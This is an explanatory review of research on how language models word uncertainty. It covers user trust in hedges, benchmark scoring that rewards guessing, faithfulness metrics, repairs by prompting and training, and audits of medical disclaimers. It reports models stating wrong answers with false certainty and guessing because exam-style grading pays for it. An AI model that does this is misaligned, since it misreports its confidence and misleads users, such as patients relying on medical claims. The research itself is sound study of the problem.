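If raters teach models to leave out hedges, the effect on users depends on how they read an answer without one. *Relying on the Unreliable* also studies this question, but first tests how models from 2023 expressed confidence. The researchers gave nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic 284 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. When asked only the question, the models included a hedge or an expression of certainty in just 5% of their answers. This rose to 65% when the researchers also asked them to indicate how sure they were, but six of the nine models then expressed certainty significantly more often than doubt. The wording gave some indication of whether an answer was correct, since answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged answers only 32%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Still,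 almost half of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong.

In the first experiment on users, 25 people in the United States saw questions about the capitals of little-known countries, each with the opening words of a reply from a fictional AI agent called Marvin. They could rely on Marvin or choose to look up the answer later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time both when it expressed certainty and when it used a plain statement such as "The answer is". When Marvin hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Readers treated the absence of a hedge as confidence, so a model that omits hedges because raters dislike them will seem sure of claims it might well get wrong.

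The researchers then ran three versions of a 50-question game, each with 25 new participants, who got feedback after every question. Participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking it up. Marvin was wrong half the time, so anyone who always relied on it, or never did, would finish with zero points. Participants could finish above zero only by using Marvin's wording to decide when to rely on it.

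| Marvin's wording | Participants' accuracy in early rounds with misleading wording | In later rounds with accurate wording |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident: sounds certain on five wrong answers early on | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident: hedges on five right answers early on | 66% | 98% |

In the third version, Marvin's wording was accurate throughout, and participants averaged 97%. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of the answers it stated with certainty and almost none of the ones it hedged. People can learn to use hedges very well when the hedged answers are the ones more likely to be wrong and people find out each time whether the answer was right.

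Participants recovered fully from needless hedges but not from false certainty, even after 30 accurate rounds. Five overconfident answers were also enough to make Marvin's hedges less useful. Participants who had seen those answers started to rely more on its hedged answers (9% compared with 3%), although every hedged answer in their version was wrong.

These results come from trivia questions with immediate feedback, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to filter out people who weren't trying. The experiments show that people can learn what a model's hedges mean when they get immediate feedback, but medical users seldom do. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice about ibuprofen, for example, may never learn whether it was right.

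### Why guessing pays under exam-style grading

Developers also compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and try to improve their scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of marking these tests rewards guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

If the model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing therefore scores better on average unless the guess is certain to be wrong.

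The remedy they propose is to deduct points for errors and to state the deduction in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. The *pt* terms cancel, leaving *p* > *t*. The model should answer exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold.

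For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this case, but their formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 would put the break-even point at two thirds.) A model that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 60%, it loses 0.6 points on average and would score better by answering "I don't know". At 75%, both choices average zero points.

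Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model can reliably answer 60 of them and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score without penalty | Score with 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses when unsure | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |
| Admits when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

Under the usual marking, the guessing model scores 10 points higher, even though it makes 30 false claims and the other model makes none. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a scale of 1 to 10, and they suspect that the grader may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details. They add that one more test for false claims won't change much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

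This argument is about abstaining, but it also suggests why models might keep adding disclaimers even when they stop expressing real doubt. One example is a medical question, graded in the usual way, whose correct answer is that a drug is safe in pregnancy.

| Answer | Likely score |
|---|---|
| "It is safe." | 1 |
| "It is safe. I am an AI, not a doctor." | 1 |
| "It is probably safe." | 1 if the grader looks only for the answer, possibly 0 if not |
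| "It may or may not be safe." | 0 |
| "I don't know." | 0 |

The role disclaimer doesn't lower the score because it leaves the answer intact. A hedge can lose a point if it blurs the answer, and abstaining always does. A model under pressure from this scoring, but with a rule or habit that calls for caution, could satisfy both by making a firm claim and attaching a disclaimer. This is an inference from the scoring, not a finding. The scoring doesn't reward disclaimers either, so the push to include them must come from elsewhere, such as example answers or written rules.

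Kalai and colleagues use a calculation and a survey of benchmarks to show that guessing is the best strategy under this marking scheme. They do not show that benchmark marking caused the confident errors of any particular chatbot. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models under different marking schemes.

Their scheme also leaves out the middle of OpenAI's ranking, where hedged answers belong. OpenAI attaches no numbers to its ranking, but a grader could, for example, give a confident right answer 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.8, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −2 and a confident wrong answer −3. A hedge would then lower the score by 0.2 points when the answer is right and raise it by 1 point when it is wrong. A model would score best by answering plainly when its chance of being right is above about 83%, hedging between about 71% and 83%, and giving no answer below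 that. Hedges would then mark the less certain answers, as a useful caveat should. A role disclaimer would still have no effect on the score unless the grader deducted points for clutter.

### Instructions to the deployed model

A company can change a model's caveats after training by changing the model's instructions. OpenAI made a similar change in January 2026, when it updated the standing instructions behind GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality to make it more conversational. Businesses that build on a model can also add instructions. In one *Model Spec* example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user asks for its opinion. "I don't have any opinions on that" would be acceptable without the developer's instruction, but OpenAI counts it as a violation when the instruction is present. The same model may therefore give a neutrality statement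 in one product and a firm opinion in another.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, changing the prompt while keeping the models and questions the same raised the share of answers expressing certainty or doubt from 5% to 65%. This is good evidence that instructions affect how often models use such expressions. But prompting a model to hedge more does not necessarily make it hedge when it should. When Kalai and colleagues asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

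Giving a model better information doesn't guarantee good wording. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions and had them choose from fixed lists of phrases, such as "very likely" or "somewhat uncertain". The models usually chose the same phrase for the same input, but their choices often did not follow the order of the underlying numbers, especially for uncertainty. This remained true when the prompt included the exact figures that the phrases should describe. Most of the models were small, but one was GPT-5.4. The researchers suggest that the problem is turning numbers into words. If so, removing the reward for guessing would not by itself produce accurate hedges.

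### Telling the causes apart

The evidence on why models add caveats is stronger for some caveats than for others. Experiments show that prompts change how often models hedge, and comparisons of models suggest that preference training makes them hedge less. The main evidence on role disclaimers and referrals is that OpenAI asks for them in writing. A written rule covers neutrality statements on contested questions, but the same rule prohibits false neutrality on settled ones, so a needless neutrality statement must come from another source or from applying the rule too widely.

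Whatever a company's motive for adding caveats, it has to add them through example answers, ratings or instructions. One motive may be fear of lawsuits. OpenAI lists protection from legal and reputational harm among its goals, and a later section covers liability.

It is hard to tell from changes over time why models add caveats. Researchers have measured a fall in medical disclaimers (described in the section on audits), but companies change their training text, example answers, reward models and instructions between releases, and rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to separate the effects. A fall in role disclaimers could also be consistent with OpenAI's rule, since a referral alone satisfies it.

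None of the experiments described here isolates the cause of disclaimers in a deployed chatbot. A developer could do so by training two copies of one base model on the same example answers, with the disclaimers deleted from one set. If both copies then went through the same preference training and received the same instructions, any difference in their medical answers would come from the examples. A second pair could share the examples but use different reward models, one trained on ratings that ignored disclaimers. The developer would need to count false claims as well as disclaimers, because a model might stop producing the phrase "I am an AI, not a doctor" but still make the same mistakes.

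## Tests of models: whether hedges match the model's own uncertainty

Preference training seems to make models hedge less, but counting hedges doesn't show whether models hedge the claims they are least sure of. To test that, researchers need to measure both how confident the model is in each claim and how confident the wording sounds.

Asking a model how sure it is doesn't work well. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, however good or bad their explanations were. Researchers therefore usually estimate confidence from the model's behaviour.

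### Estimating confidence without asking

A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the answer, so longer answers tend to get lower values. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a common correction, which raises the probability to the power 1/*T* for an answer of *T* tokens. A two-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has a probability of 0.36 and a corrected value of 0.6.

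The probability a model assigns to an answer reflects both doubt about the facts and variety in wording. A model might split its probability between "1961" and "He was born in 1961", so each answer would look doubtful even though they agree. Outsiders also can't see the probabilities of some commercial models.

Researchers can also estimate a model's uncertainty by asking it the same question many times and checking whether the answers agree. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) collected 20 extra answers to each question and had another language model count how many contradicted the original. If five of the 20 do, the model's estimated confidence in its claim is 1 − 5/20, or 75%. On 100 examples, these estimates correlated at 0.97 with estimates based on the researchers' own labels.

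The method works with any chatbot, but it is expensive. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) paid about $25 to evaluate one model on about 1,000 questions. The method also measures only how stable the answers are, so a model that repeats the same mistake 20 times gets a confidence of 100%.

Yona and colleagues score an answer's wording by its decisiveness, which they define as the probability a reader would assign to the claim from the answer alone. A plain statement scores about 1, and one hedged with "possibly" scores much lower. A language model also assigns these scores, but less reliably than it spots contradictions. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) compared scores for 300 hedged answers with human ratings of the hedges. The correlation was 0.21 with the 2024 instructions and 0.67 with the best of several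 new versions. Even at 0.67, the scores are noisy, so small differences between models mean little.

### Calibration error and faithfulness

Calibration error compares confidence with the facts. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of width 0.1, and find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

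ECE = Σ<sub>*b*</sub> (*n*<sub>*b*</sub>/*N*) × |accuracy<sub>*b*</sub> − confidence<sub>*b*</sub>|

Here *n*<sub>*b*</sub> is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Faithfulness compares confidence with the wording instead. For an answer that makes *n* claims, the formula of Yona and colleagues is

faithfulness = 1 − (1/*n*) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|.

Five invented answers, each with one claim, show the difference.

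| Answer | Wording | Decisiveness | Confidence | Right? | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "It is" | 1.0 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.9 |
| B | "It is" | 1.0 | 0.9 | No | 0.9 |
| C | "It is" | 1.0 | 0.4 | Yes | 0.4 |
| D | "It is possibly" | 0.4 | 0.4 | No | 1.0 |
| E | "It is almost certainly" | 0.9 | 0.4 | No | 0.5 |

A and B share a bin with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.5, a gap of 0.4. C, D and E share a bin with confidence 0.4 and accuracy 0.33, a gap of 0.07. The expected calibration error is 2/5 × 0.4 + 3/5 × 0.07, or about 0.20, and rewording the answers wouldn't change it.

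Average faithfulness is 0.74, and it doesn't depend on whether the claims are true. D gets a perfect score even though it is false, because its hedge matches the model's confidence. The lowest score goes to C, a true claim that the model stated as fact despite having low confidence in it.

When an answer makes several claims, the average score can hide a mismatch in the most important one. Suppose a chatbot writes, "Ibuprofen reduces inflammation. It probably raises blood pressure a little. It is safe with lisinopril." The claims score 1.0, 0.7 and 1.0 for decisiveness, while the model's confidence in them is 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. The gaps are 0, 0.2 and 0.5, so faithfulness, which is one minus the average gap, is a fairly high 0.77. Yet the model stated the safety claim without a hedge when it was only half sure of it.

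To compare models, Yona and colleagues group answers into ten bins by confidence and give every bin equal weight. They call the resulting score conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A model that never hedges scores 0.5, because its faithfulness equals its confidence, which averages 0.5 across the bins. They treat 0.5 as the baseline for wording unrelated to confidence.

Some models score too well against that baseline. A model that attached the same fifty-fifty hedge to every claim would have an average gap of only 0.25 and score 0.75, although its hedges would carry no information about any particular answer. A cMFG of 0.7 therefore shows that a model has stopped sounding certain about everything, but not that it hedges the right claims.

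In 2024, Yona and colleagues scored GPT and Gemini models on how well their hedging matched their own uncertainty, using two sets of factual questions. When the prompt didn't mention uncertainty, the models produced no hedges and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When the prompt asked for hedges, the highest score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one of the two sets. Even in the best cases, how decisively a model answered correlated only weakly with its confidence.

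### Whether a hedge has a stable meaning

These scores depend on how people read hedges. A model that consistently used "perhaps" for claims it was very sure of would get a poor faithfulness score, but a regular user could learn what its "perhaps" meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions to see whether each model used hedges consistently in its own way.

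For each hedge, the researchers averaged the model's confidence over all the sentences containing it, then checked how well this average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. If "I think" goes with 80% confidence in trivia and 50% in maths, a user who learned its meaning from trivia would trust the maths answers too much.

| Model | Prediction error, same task | Prediction error, different task | Spread between hedges | Agreement in ranking across tasks |
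|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The averages were fairly good guides within one task, but when the task changed, GPT-5's typical error rose from 11 percentage points to 26. An error of that size could make a 50% chance look like a 76% chance.

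The fourth column gives the standard deviation of the hedges' average confidence, divided by the mean. If a model had five hedges that stood for 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% confidence, the figure would be about 0.5. None of the 13 models exceeded 0.29, so each model's hedges stood for fairly similar levels of confidence. This makes Gemini 3.1 Pro's small errors less impressive. If all of a model's hedges mean nearly the same thing, their averages will transfer easily to a new task, but a user learns little from which hedge the model chose.

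For most models, the high rank correlations in the last column depend largely on Liu and Cohan's decision to count the absence of a hedge as one of the markers. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's hedges kept the same order in every task. When Liu and Cohan left out the absence of a hedge, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it hardly changed for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. So for most models, whether a model hedged was more informative than whether it said "probably" or "possibly".

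The prompt called for brief answers with at most one hedge per sentence. Results could differ for long medical answers with several hedges and exceptions.

### Consistent words with the wrong strength

Another group of tests measures how models interpret words for probability, without measuring the models' own confidence. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". They compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people.

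The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, but most of their numbers were higher. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51 for models and 37 for people. If a model used the word to express a 51% chance, the average reader would take it to mean 37% and think the model less sure than it was, whereas the usual complaint is that models sound too sure. But people also disagree about "possible", which some read as near zero and others as near 50.

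Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and later asked what number that word stood for. Most models returned a number reasonably close to the original, but a few did no better than chance.

A model can define a hedge sensibly and still misuse it. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) introduces a method called VOCAL, which assigns each hedge a numerical level based on how often the model's answers are right when it appears. These levels differed substantially from those found in studies of people. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave the same expression a higher number when it accompanied a statement they rated as true. This effect was much larger in models than in people.

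Consistency and calibration differ most clearly in the simulated forecasts that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues had models describe with set phrases. Each forecast had a likelihood, such as a 30% chance of a flood, and a degree of uncertainty. Two forecasts might both give a 30% chance, with most of the individual estimates between 27% and 33% in the first and between 18% and 42% in the second. The phrase for likelihood should be the same in both, but the second forecast is less certain.

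GPT-5.4 chose the same phrases every time it was given the same forecast, which earned it a perfect consistency score of 1. Its phrases for likelihood also followed the order of the numbers almost perfectly, scoring 0.96. Its phrases for uncertainty scored only 0.37, and no other model reached 0.40. The models repeatedly used moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", however wide or narrow the estimates were. A model that calls every forecast "somewhat certain" is completely consistent, but readers can't tell from the phrase which forecasts are more certain.

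The figure of 0.37 probably overstates the problem. Even the least certain forecasts had a standard deviation of only about seven percentage points, so a model had little reason to call any of them "completely uncertain". The scoring still deducted points for phrases a model never used. When the researchers ranked the forecasts by their actual spread, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

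### Repair by prompting

The easiest fix is to tell the model to hedge when it is unsure. *MetaFaith* tested 16 models on ten sets of questions and found average cMFG scores of 0.36 to 0.54 without such a request. Simple requests raised scores by up to about 0.2, and their exact wording made little difference.

Liu, Yona and colleagues then wrote longer instructions, also called MetaFaith, that describe the model as very good at monitoring its own uncertainty and give examples of hedges. Average scores were up to 0.24 higher than with a simple request to hedge, and human raters preferred the new answers 83% of the time.

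The examples of hedges seem to account for most of the improvement. On PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and things, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with a simple request, about 0.69 with instructions that offered only examples, and 0.75 with the full version. But a model would also score 0.75 if it hedged everything at fifty-fifty. When Liu and Cohan tried a similar prompt on four models, the confidence behind different hedges became harder to tell apart in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13. The prompt may partly have encouraged hedging in general, which would raise the score without helping users see which claims to check.

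### Repair by training

Training can link hedges to confidence more directly. In *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024), Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur trained models on answers whose hedges reflected the models' own confidence. The trained models' hedges matched the accuracy of their answers well, particularly when an answer made only one claim.

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, the method of Eikema and colleagues, aims to match the model's confidence whether or not the answer is right, so it needs no answer key. It has four steps:

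1. Ask the model each of 5,654 questions ten times.
2. For each answer, find the share of the other nine that don't contradict it.
3. Pick a hedge to match, such as "possible" for 40–55% or "very likely" for 80–90%, and have another model work it into the answer.
4. Train the original model on the hedged answers.

For OLMo2 13B, an openly available model, the cMFG on PopQA rose from 0.52 to 0.78. It reached 0.76 and 0.77 on two other question sets not used in training, though these also contained short factual questions. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

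A score of 0.78 is only slightly higher than uniform hedging would get, but the tuned model's wording ranged from "impossible" to "certain". However, it marked 54% of its PopQA answers "impossible" or "almost impossible", so a user who asked who directed a film would often get a name that was almost certainly wrong, which is less useful than "I don't know".

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with rewards instead of example answers in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. The model writes a confidence score after each sentence, and training rewards scores that match how much its repeated answers agree. The model also predicts how well its scores will match. Among answers whose scores match better than average, training gives extra weight to those with more accurate predictions. A second model then turns the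 scores into hedges.

The researchers trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten tasks, including maths and science. They used a revised version of cMFG, so the scores below aren't directly comparable with those above.

| Qwen3-8B | Average faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.54 | 55% |
| With MetaFaith instructions | 0.63 | 51% |
| After Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.67 | 38% |
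| After rewards without the self-prediction step | 0.51 | 59% |
| After the full method | 0.83 | 57% |

The full method did well on unfamiliar tasks, scoring at least 0.82 on each of the ten. GPT-5, even with MetaFaith instructions, averaged 0.61, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.70. These results come from the method's inventors. They applied it only to models with up to eight billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), so it may work less well on larger ones.

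Liu, Caciularu and colleagues got less favourable results from the older methods than the original reports did. *MetaFaith* reported that accuracy was largely unchanged, but in these tests it fell by four points. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning lowered accuracy by 17 points on the model tested here, far more than on the models Eikema and colleagues had used. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues also describe that method as effective mainly on questions like those in its training, but their own figures don't clearly support this, since the tuned model scored 0.57 on PopQA and 0.66 on maths.

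Another approach rewrites a model's hedges after it answers, without changing the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) does this, but its best results require asking the model the same question repeatedly, so every answer takes more computation. The rewritten hedges can also be only as good as the confidence estimate behind them.

### When the confidence itself is wrong

All these repairs address hedges that don't match the model's confidence. It is a separate failure when the confidence itself is misplaced. Suppose a man with weak kidneys asks whether he can take ibuprofen with lisinopril, and a chatbot wrongly replies, "Yes, they are safe together." The model could have been unsure and left out the hedge, or it could have been confident in a false answer.

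| Failure | If asked 20 more times | What would fix the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The wording misreports the confidence | 10 answers say the drugs are safe together and 10 say they aren't | A hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but" |
| The confidence misjudges the facts | All 20 say the drugs are safe together | Better information about the drugs |

In the second case, the reply is perfectly faithful, with a score of 1, because the model's confidence is 100% and its wording is fully decisive. Adding a hedge would lower the score. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent a model from being confidently wrong, because it only puts into words the uncertainty the model already has.

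Trying to bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy can make its hedges match its own uncertainty less well. Liu, Yona and colleagues tested Fact-and-Reflection, a technique meant to bring confidence closer to accuracy by having the model list relevant facts and reflect on them before answering. On PopQA, it cut GPT-4o mini's cMFG, which measures how well hedges match the model's uncertainty, from 0.57 to 0.21.

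Some models' expressions of uncertainty track their accuracy to a useful degree. *It's All Training* (2026) describes four small models trained on reasoning text that marked individual claims as confident or uncertain. In three of them, answers were less accurate when uncertain marks dominated the reasoning. In the largest, 41% of the facts in those answers were correct, compared with 50% when confident marks dominated, so even then half the facts were wrong.

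The man with weak kidneys could detect the first failure by asking his question several times and noticing that the answers changed. If the model is confidently wrong, he would get the same reassurance each time, which might make him trust it more.

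## Audits of medical answers: how often disclaimers appear, and beside what

If a chatbot gives the man with weak kidneys the same false reassurance every time he asks, a line telling him to check with a pharmacist could still protect him. Researchers disagree on how often medical answers contain such a line. Sharma and colleagues reported that medical disclaimers had almost disappeared from models released in 2025. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues collected answers from four models in July 2025 and found that 97% advised the user to consult a medical professional (*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, 2026). The mental health audit by Flathers and colleagues seems to support both findings, since it found referrals in 85% of answers and role disclaimers in 11%.

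| | Sharma and colleagues | Reis and colleagues | Flathers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 common health searches, each asked three times | 227 messages that patients had sent to doctors online | 285 prompts about 19 mental health cases, each sent three times |
| Models | 17, released from 2022 to 2025 | 4 | 41 |
| What counts | Role disclaimers only | The strongest disclaimer or referral in the answer | Role disclaimers and referrals, separately |
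| Main result | 26.3% for 2022, 0.97% for 2025 | 97% with a referral | 85% with a referral, 11% with a role disclaimer |

### How much the definition explains

Reis and colleagues graded each answer on a five-step scale:

1. no disclaimer or referral
2. a general disclaimer, such as "I am not a doctor"
3. advice to see a doctor if the symptoms persist or get worse
4. advice to see a doctor
5. advice to see a doctor urgently

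Reis and colleagues recorded only the highest step that an answer reached. An answer with both "I am not a doctor" and "make an appointment with your GP" gets a 4, and they don't record the role disclaimer separately. Sharma and colleagues would count that answer as having a disclaimer because of its first phrase. An answer with only the second phrase would still get a 4 from Reis and colleagues, but Sharma and colleagues would count it as having no disclaimer.

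Flathers and colleagues applied both definitions to the same 35,055 answers, so the 74-percentage-point gap between their two results comes entirely from the difference in definitions. The gap is even wider for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol referred the user to a professional in 91% of its answers but never included a role disclaimer, so an auditor could correctly report that it adds a medical caveat 91% of the time or never, depending on the definition used.

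Three models, including Grok 3, appear in both of the other audits. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers in Grok 3's answers to medical questions, while Reis and colleagues found that 89% of its answers told the user to see a doctor, urgently or otherwise. The audits used different questions, but their different definitions of a disclaimer could alone account for most of the gap. Reis and colleagues give a similar explanation for the low rate in an earlier study, which found disclaimers in only 11% to 13% of ChatGPT's answers to questions about hepatitis B.

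### How much the questions explain

Audits disagree even when they count the same kind of caveat. GPT-3.5 Turbo put a role disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers to the mental health questions that Sharma and colleagues asked, but in only 13.0% of its answers in the audit by Flathers and colleagues, which was entirely about mental health. Prompts written as if by clinicians don't explain the low figure, because the rate was still only 24% for caregivers and 12% for patients. The gap between the two audits is larger than the whole decline that Sharma and colleagues reported, and it could have several causes. OpenAI may have changed the model between the audits. The teams also detected disclaimers differently, one by searching for set phrases and checking by hand, the other by using a language model as judge. The prompts differed greatly too. Sharma and colleagues used short queries that people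 type into search engines, while Flathers and colleagues described a person's symptoms and asked for a recommendation.

The audits also differ on which subjects get role disclaimers most often. Questions about drug safety and interactions had the lowest rate in the audit by Sharma and colleagues, at 2.5% across all models. Questions about medication had the highest rate in the other audit, at 21.4%, compared with 7.7% for therapy and 5.2% for apps. One possible reason is that a question about whether two drugs interact asks for a fact, while "Are there any meds you would recommend for me?" asks the model to act as a prescriber. Role disclaimers may therefore depend more on what the user asks the model to do than on the subject.

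Reis and colleagues also chose questions for which a referral was a suitable answer. A doctor screened 1,000 messages and kept only those from people who had undiagnosed symptoms, wanted advice and had not yet seen anyone about the problem. "See a doctor" is a sensible reply to most such messages, but a less obvious one to someone asking what a word on a lab report means.

### How much the choice of models explains

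Sharma and colleagues sent all their questions to the models between February and April 2025, so "2022" and "2025" refer to when a model came out. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model from 2022, while three are from 2023 and four from 2025. Each yearly figure is the simple average of that year's models, and the reported fall of 8.1 percentage points a year is the slope of a straight line through the four yearly averages.

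The 2024 average also depends heavily on one model. It was 7.5% across nine models, but Gemini 1.5 Flash's rate was 57.2%, so the other eight averaged only about 1.3%. Most models had nearly stopped using role disclaimers by 2024, and including Gemini 1.5 Flash in the average made the decline look more gradual than it was.

The decline also looks less universal once later models are included. Grok 3's answers had no role disclaimers in the audit by Sharma and colleagues, but 47% of Grok 4.3's answers about mental health had them. Flathers and colleagues saw no clear pattern across model families or generations, although their figures for individual models show a fall within several recent product lines.

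| Models, older to newer | With a role disclaimer | With a referral |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.0%, 5.0%, 0.0% | 93.0%, 85.3%, 90.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.7 Flash | 19.3%, 2.1%, 0.4% | 93.3%, 87.3%, 80.7% |
| Grok 4.3, 4.5, 4.6 | 47.4%, 40.2%, 28.5% | 97.7%, 97.3%, 92.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus, 3.7 Plus, 3.8 Max | 91.0%, 45.0%, 1.9% | 98.0%, 84.1%, 94.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.6, 5 | 1.1%, 1.5%, 1.8% | 69.7%, 67.6%, 77.4% |

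The table leaves out models that would make the trend less clear, such as two smaller Qwen models with rates of 1.3% and 3.2%. Still, the fall among OpenAI's models is the best-supported part of the decline, because it appears in both audits, which used different questions and detection methods. Referrals changed much less. GPT-5.6 Sol refers users almost as often as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, although it no longer gives the role disclaimer at all.

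So the audits conflict less than one would think from their headline figures. Recent models from several developers rarely state that they aren't doctors, but most still tell people to see one. The section on training explains why the reasons for the change are hard to separate.

### Referrals and the urgency of the case

A referral in nearly every answer could still be informative if its strength varied with the urgency of the case. Reis and colleagues had a doctor and a psychologist sort the 227 messages into 77 low-urgency, 110 intermediate and 40 high-urgency cases. All four models gave stronger advice for more urgent cases. Of the 160 answers to high-urgency messages, all but four told the user outright to see a doctor. Of the 308 answers to low-urgency messages, 15 told the user to seek help urgently.

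The models were worse at withholding an ordinary referral when a message was low-urgency, meaning that online advice was enough to begin with. Across the low-urgency and intermediate messages, 131 answers contained something weaker than a plain instruction to see a doctor. Even if all 131 were replies to low-urgency messages, the other 177 low-urgency answers (57%) would still have told the user to see a doctor. Users can therefore learn much less from being told to see their GP than from being told to go to the emergency department now.

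These grades are approximate. GPT-4o assigned most of them, and its agreement with two doctors on a sample ranged from 0.42 to 0.71, depending on which model had written the answers (1 is perfect agreement). The doctors agreed with each other somewhat more, at 0.58 to 0.76.

Role disclaimers don't follow urgency in the same way. Sharma and colleagues found them in 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 14.1% of answers about managing symptoms. A reminder that a chatbot wrote the answer may be less necessary when the answer begins with "call an ambulance". In the audit by Flathers and colleagues, role disclaimers were slightly more common for chronic insomnia (13.3%) than for a first episode of schizophrenia (12.6%) or anorexia (10.2%). Referrals were also less common for schizophrenia (82.5%) than for social anxiety (92.5%). The cases were only roughly matched for severity, but a reader couldn't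 use either caveat to judge how serious a condition was.

### Who appears to be asking

Flathers and colleagues wrote each case in three ways. The clinician's version was in the clipped style of a medical chart, the caregiver's was in plain English, and the patient's was typed hurriedly with misspellings. The models included referrals in 66% of answers to the clinician's version and 95% of answers to each of the others. All 41 models referred clinicians less often than lay users, but the size of the difference varied. Claude Opus 4.5 included a referral in 18% of its answers to clinicians and 86% of its answers to patients, while Gemini 2.5 Pro included one in 93% of its answers to clinicians and 94% of its answers to patients.

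A lower rate for clinicians isn't necessarily a fault, since a psychiatrist gains little from advice to consult a professional. Flathers and colleagues also point out a flaw in the comparison. The clinician's version named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that involved a condition, while the caregiver's named it in six and the patient's in seven. The missing diagnosis may have prompted some of the extra referrals.

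Another audit avoids this problem. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations*, asked three models 25 questions about Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness that can damage the arteries of the heart. They asked each question three times plainly, three times as a parent and three times as a doctor. The disease was the same in every version. They counted an answer as cautionary if it contained a referral or an explicit disclaimer.

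| Answers with a caution | Asked plainly | Asked as a parent | Asked as a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 73.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.3% | 73.3% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69.3% | 77.3% | 20.0% |

Mentioning a parent more than doubled the rate of cautions in GPT-4o's answers, and mentioning a doctor almost eliminated them. The prompts also asked for language suited to each reader, and the doctor's prompt asked for as much detail as possible, so the asker's role wasn't the only difference. But the result agrees with the larger audit, and together they make it likely that models adjust their caveats to the apparent reader.

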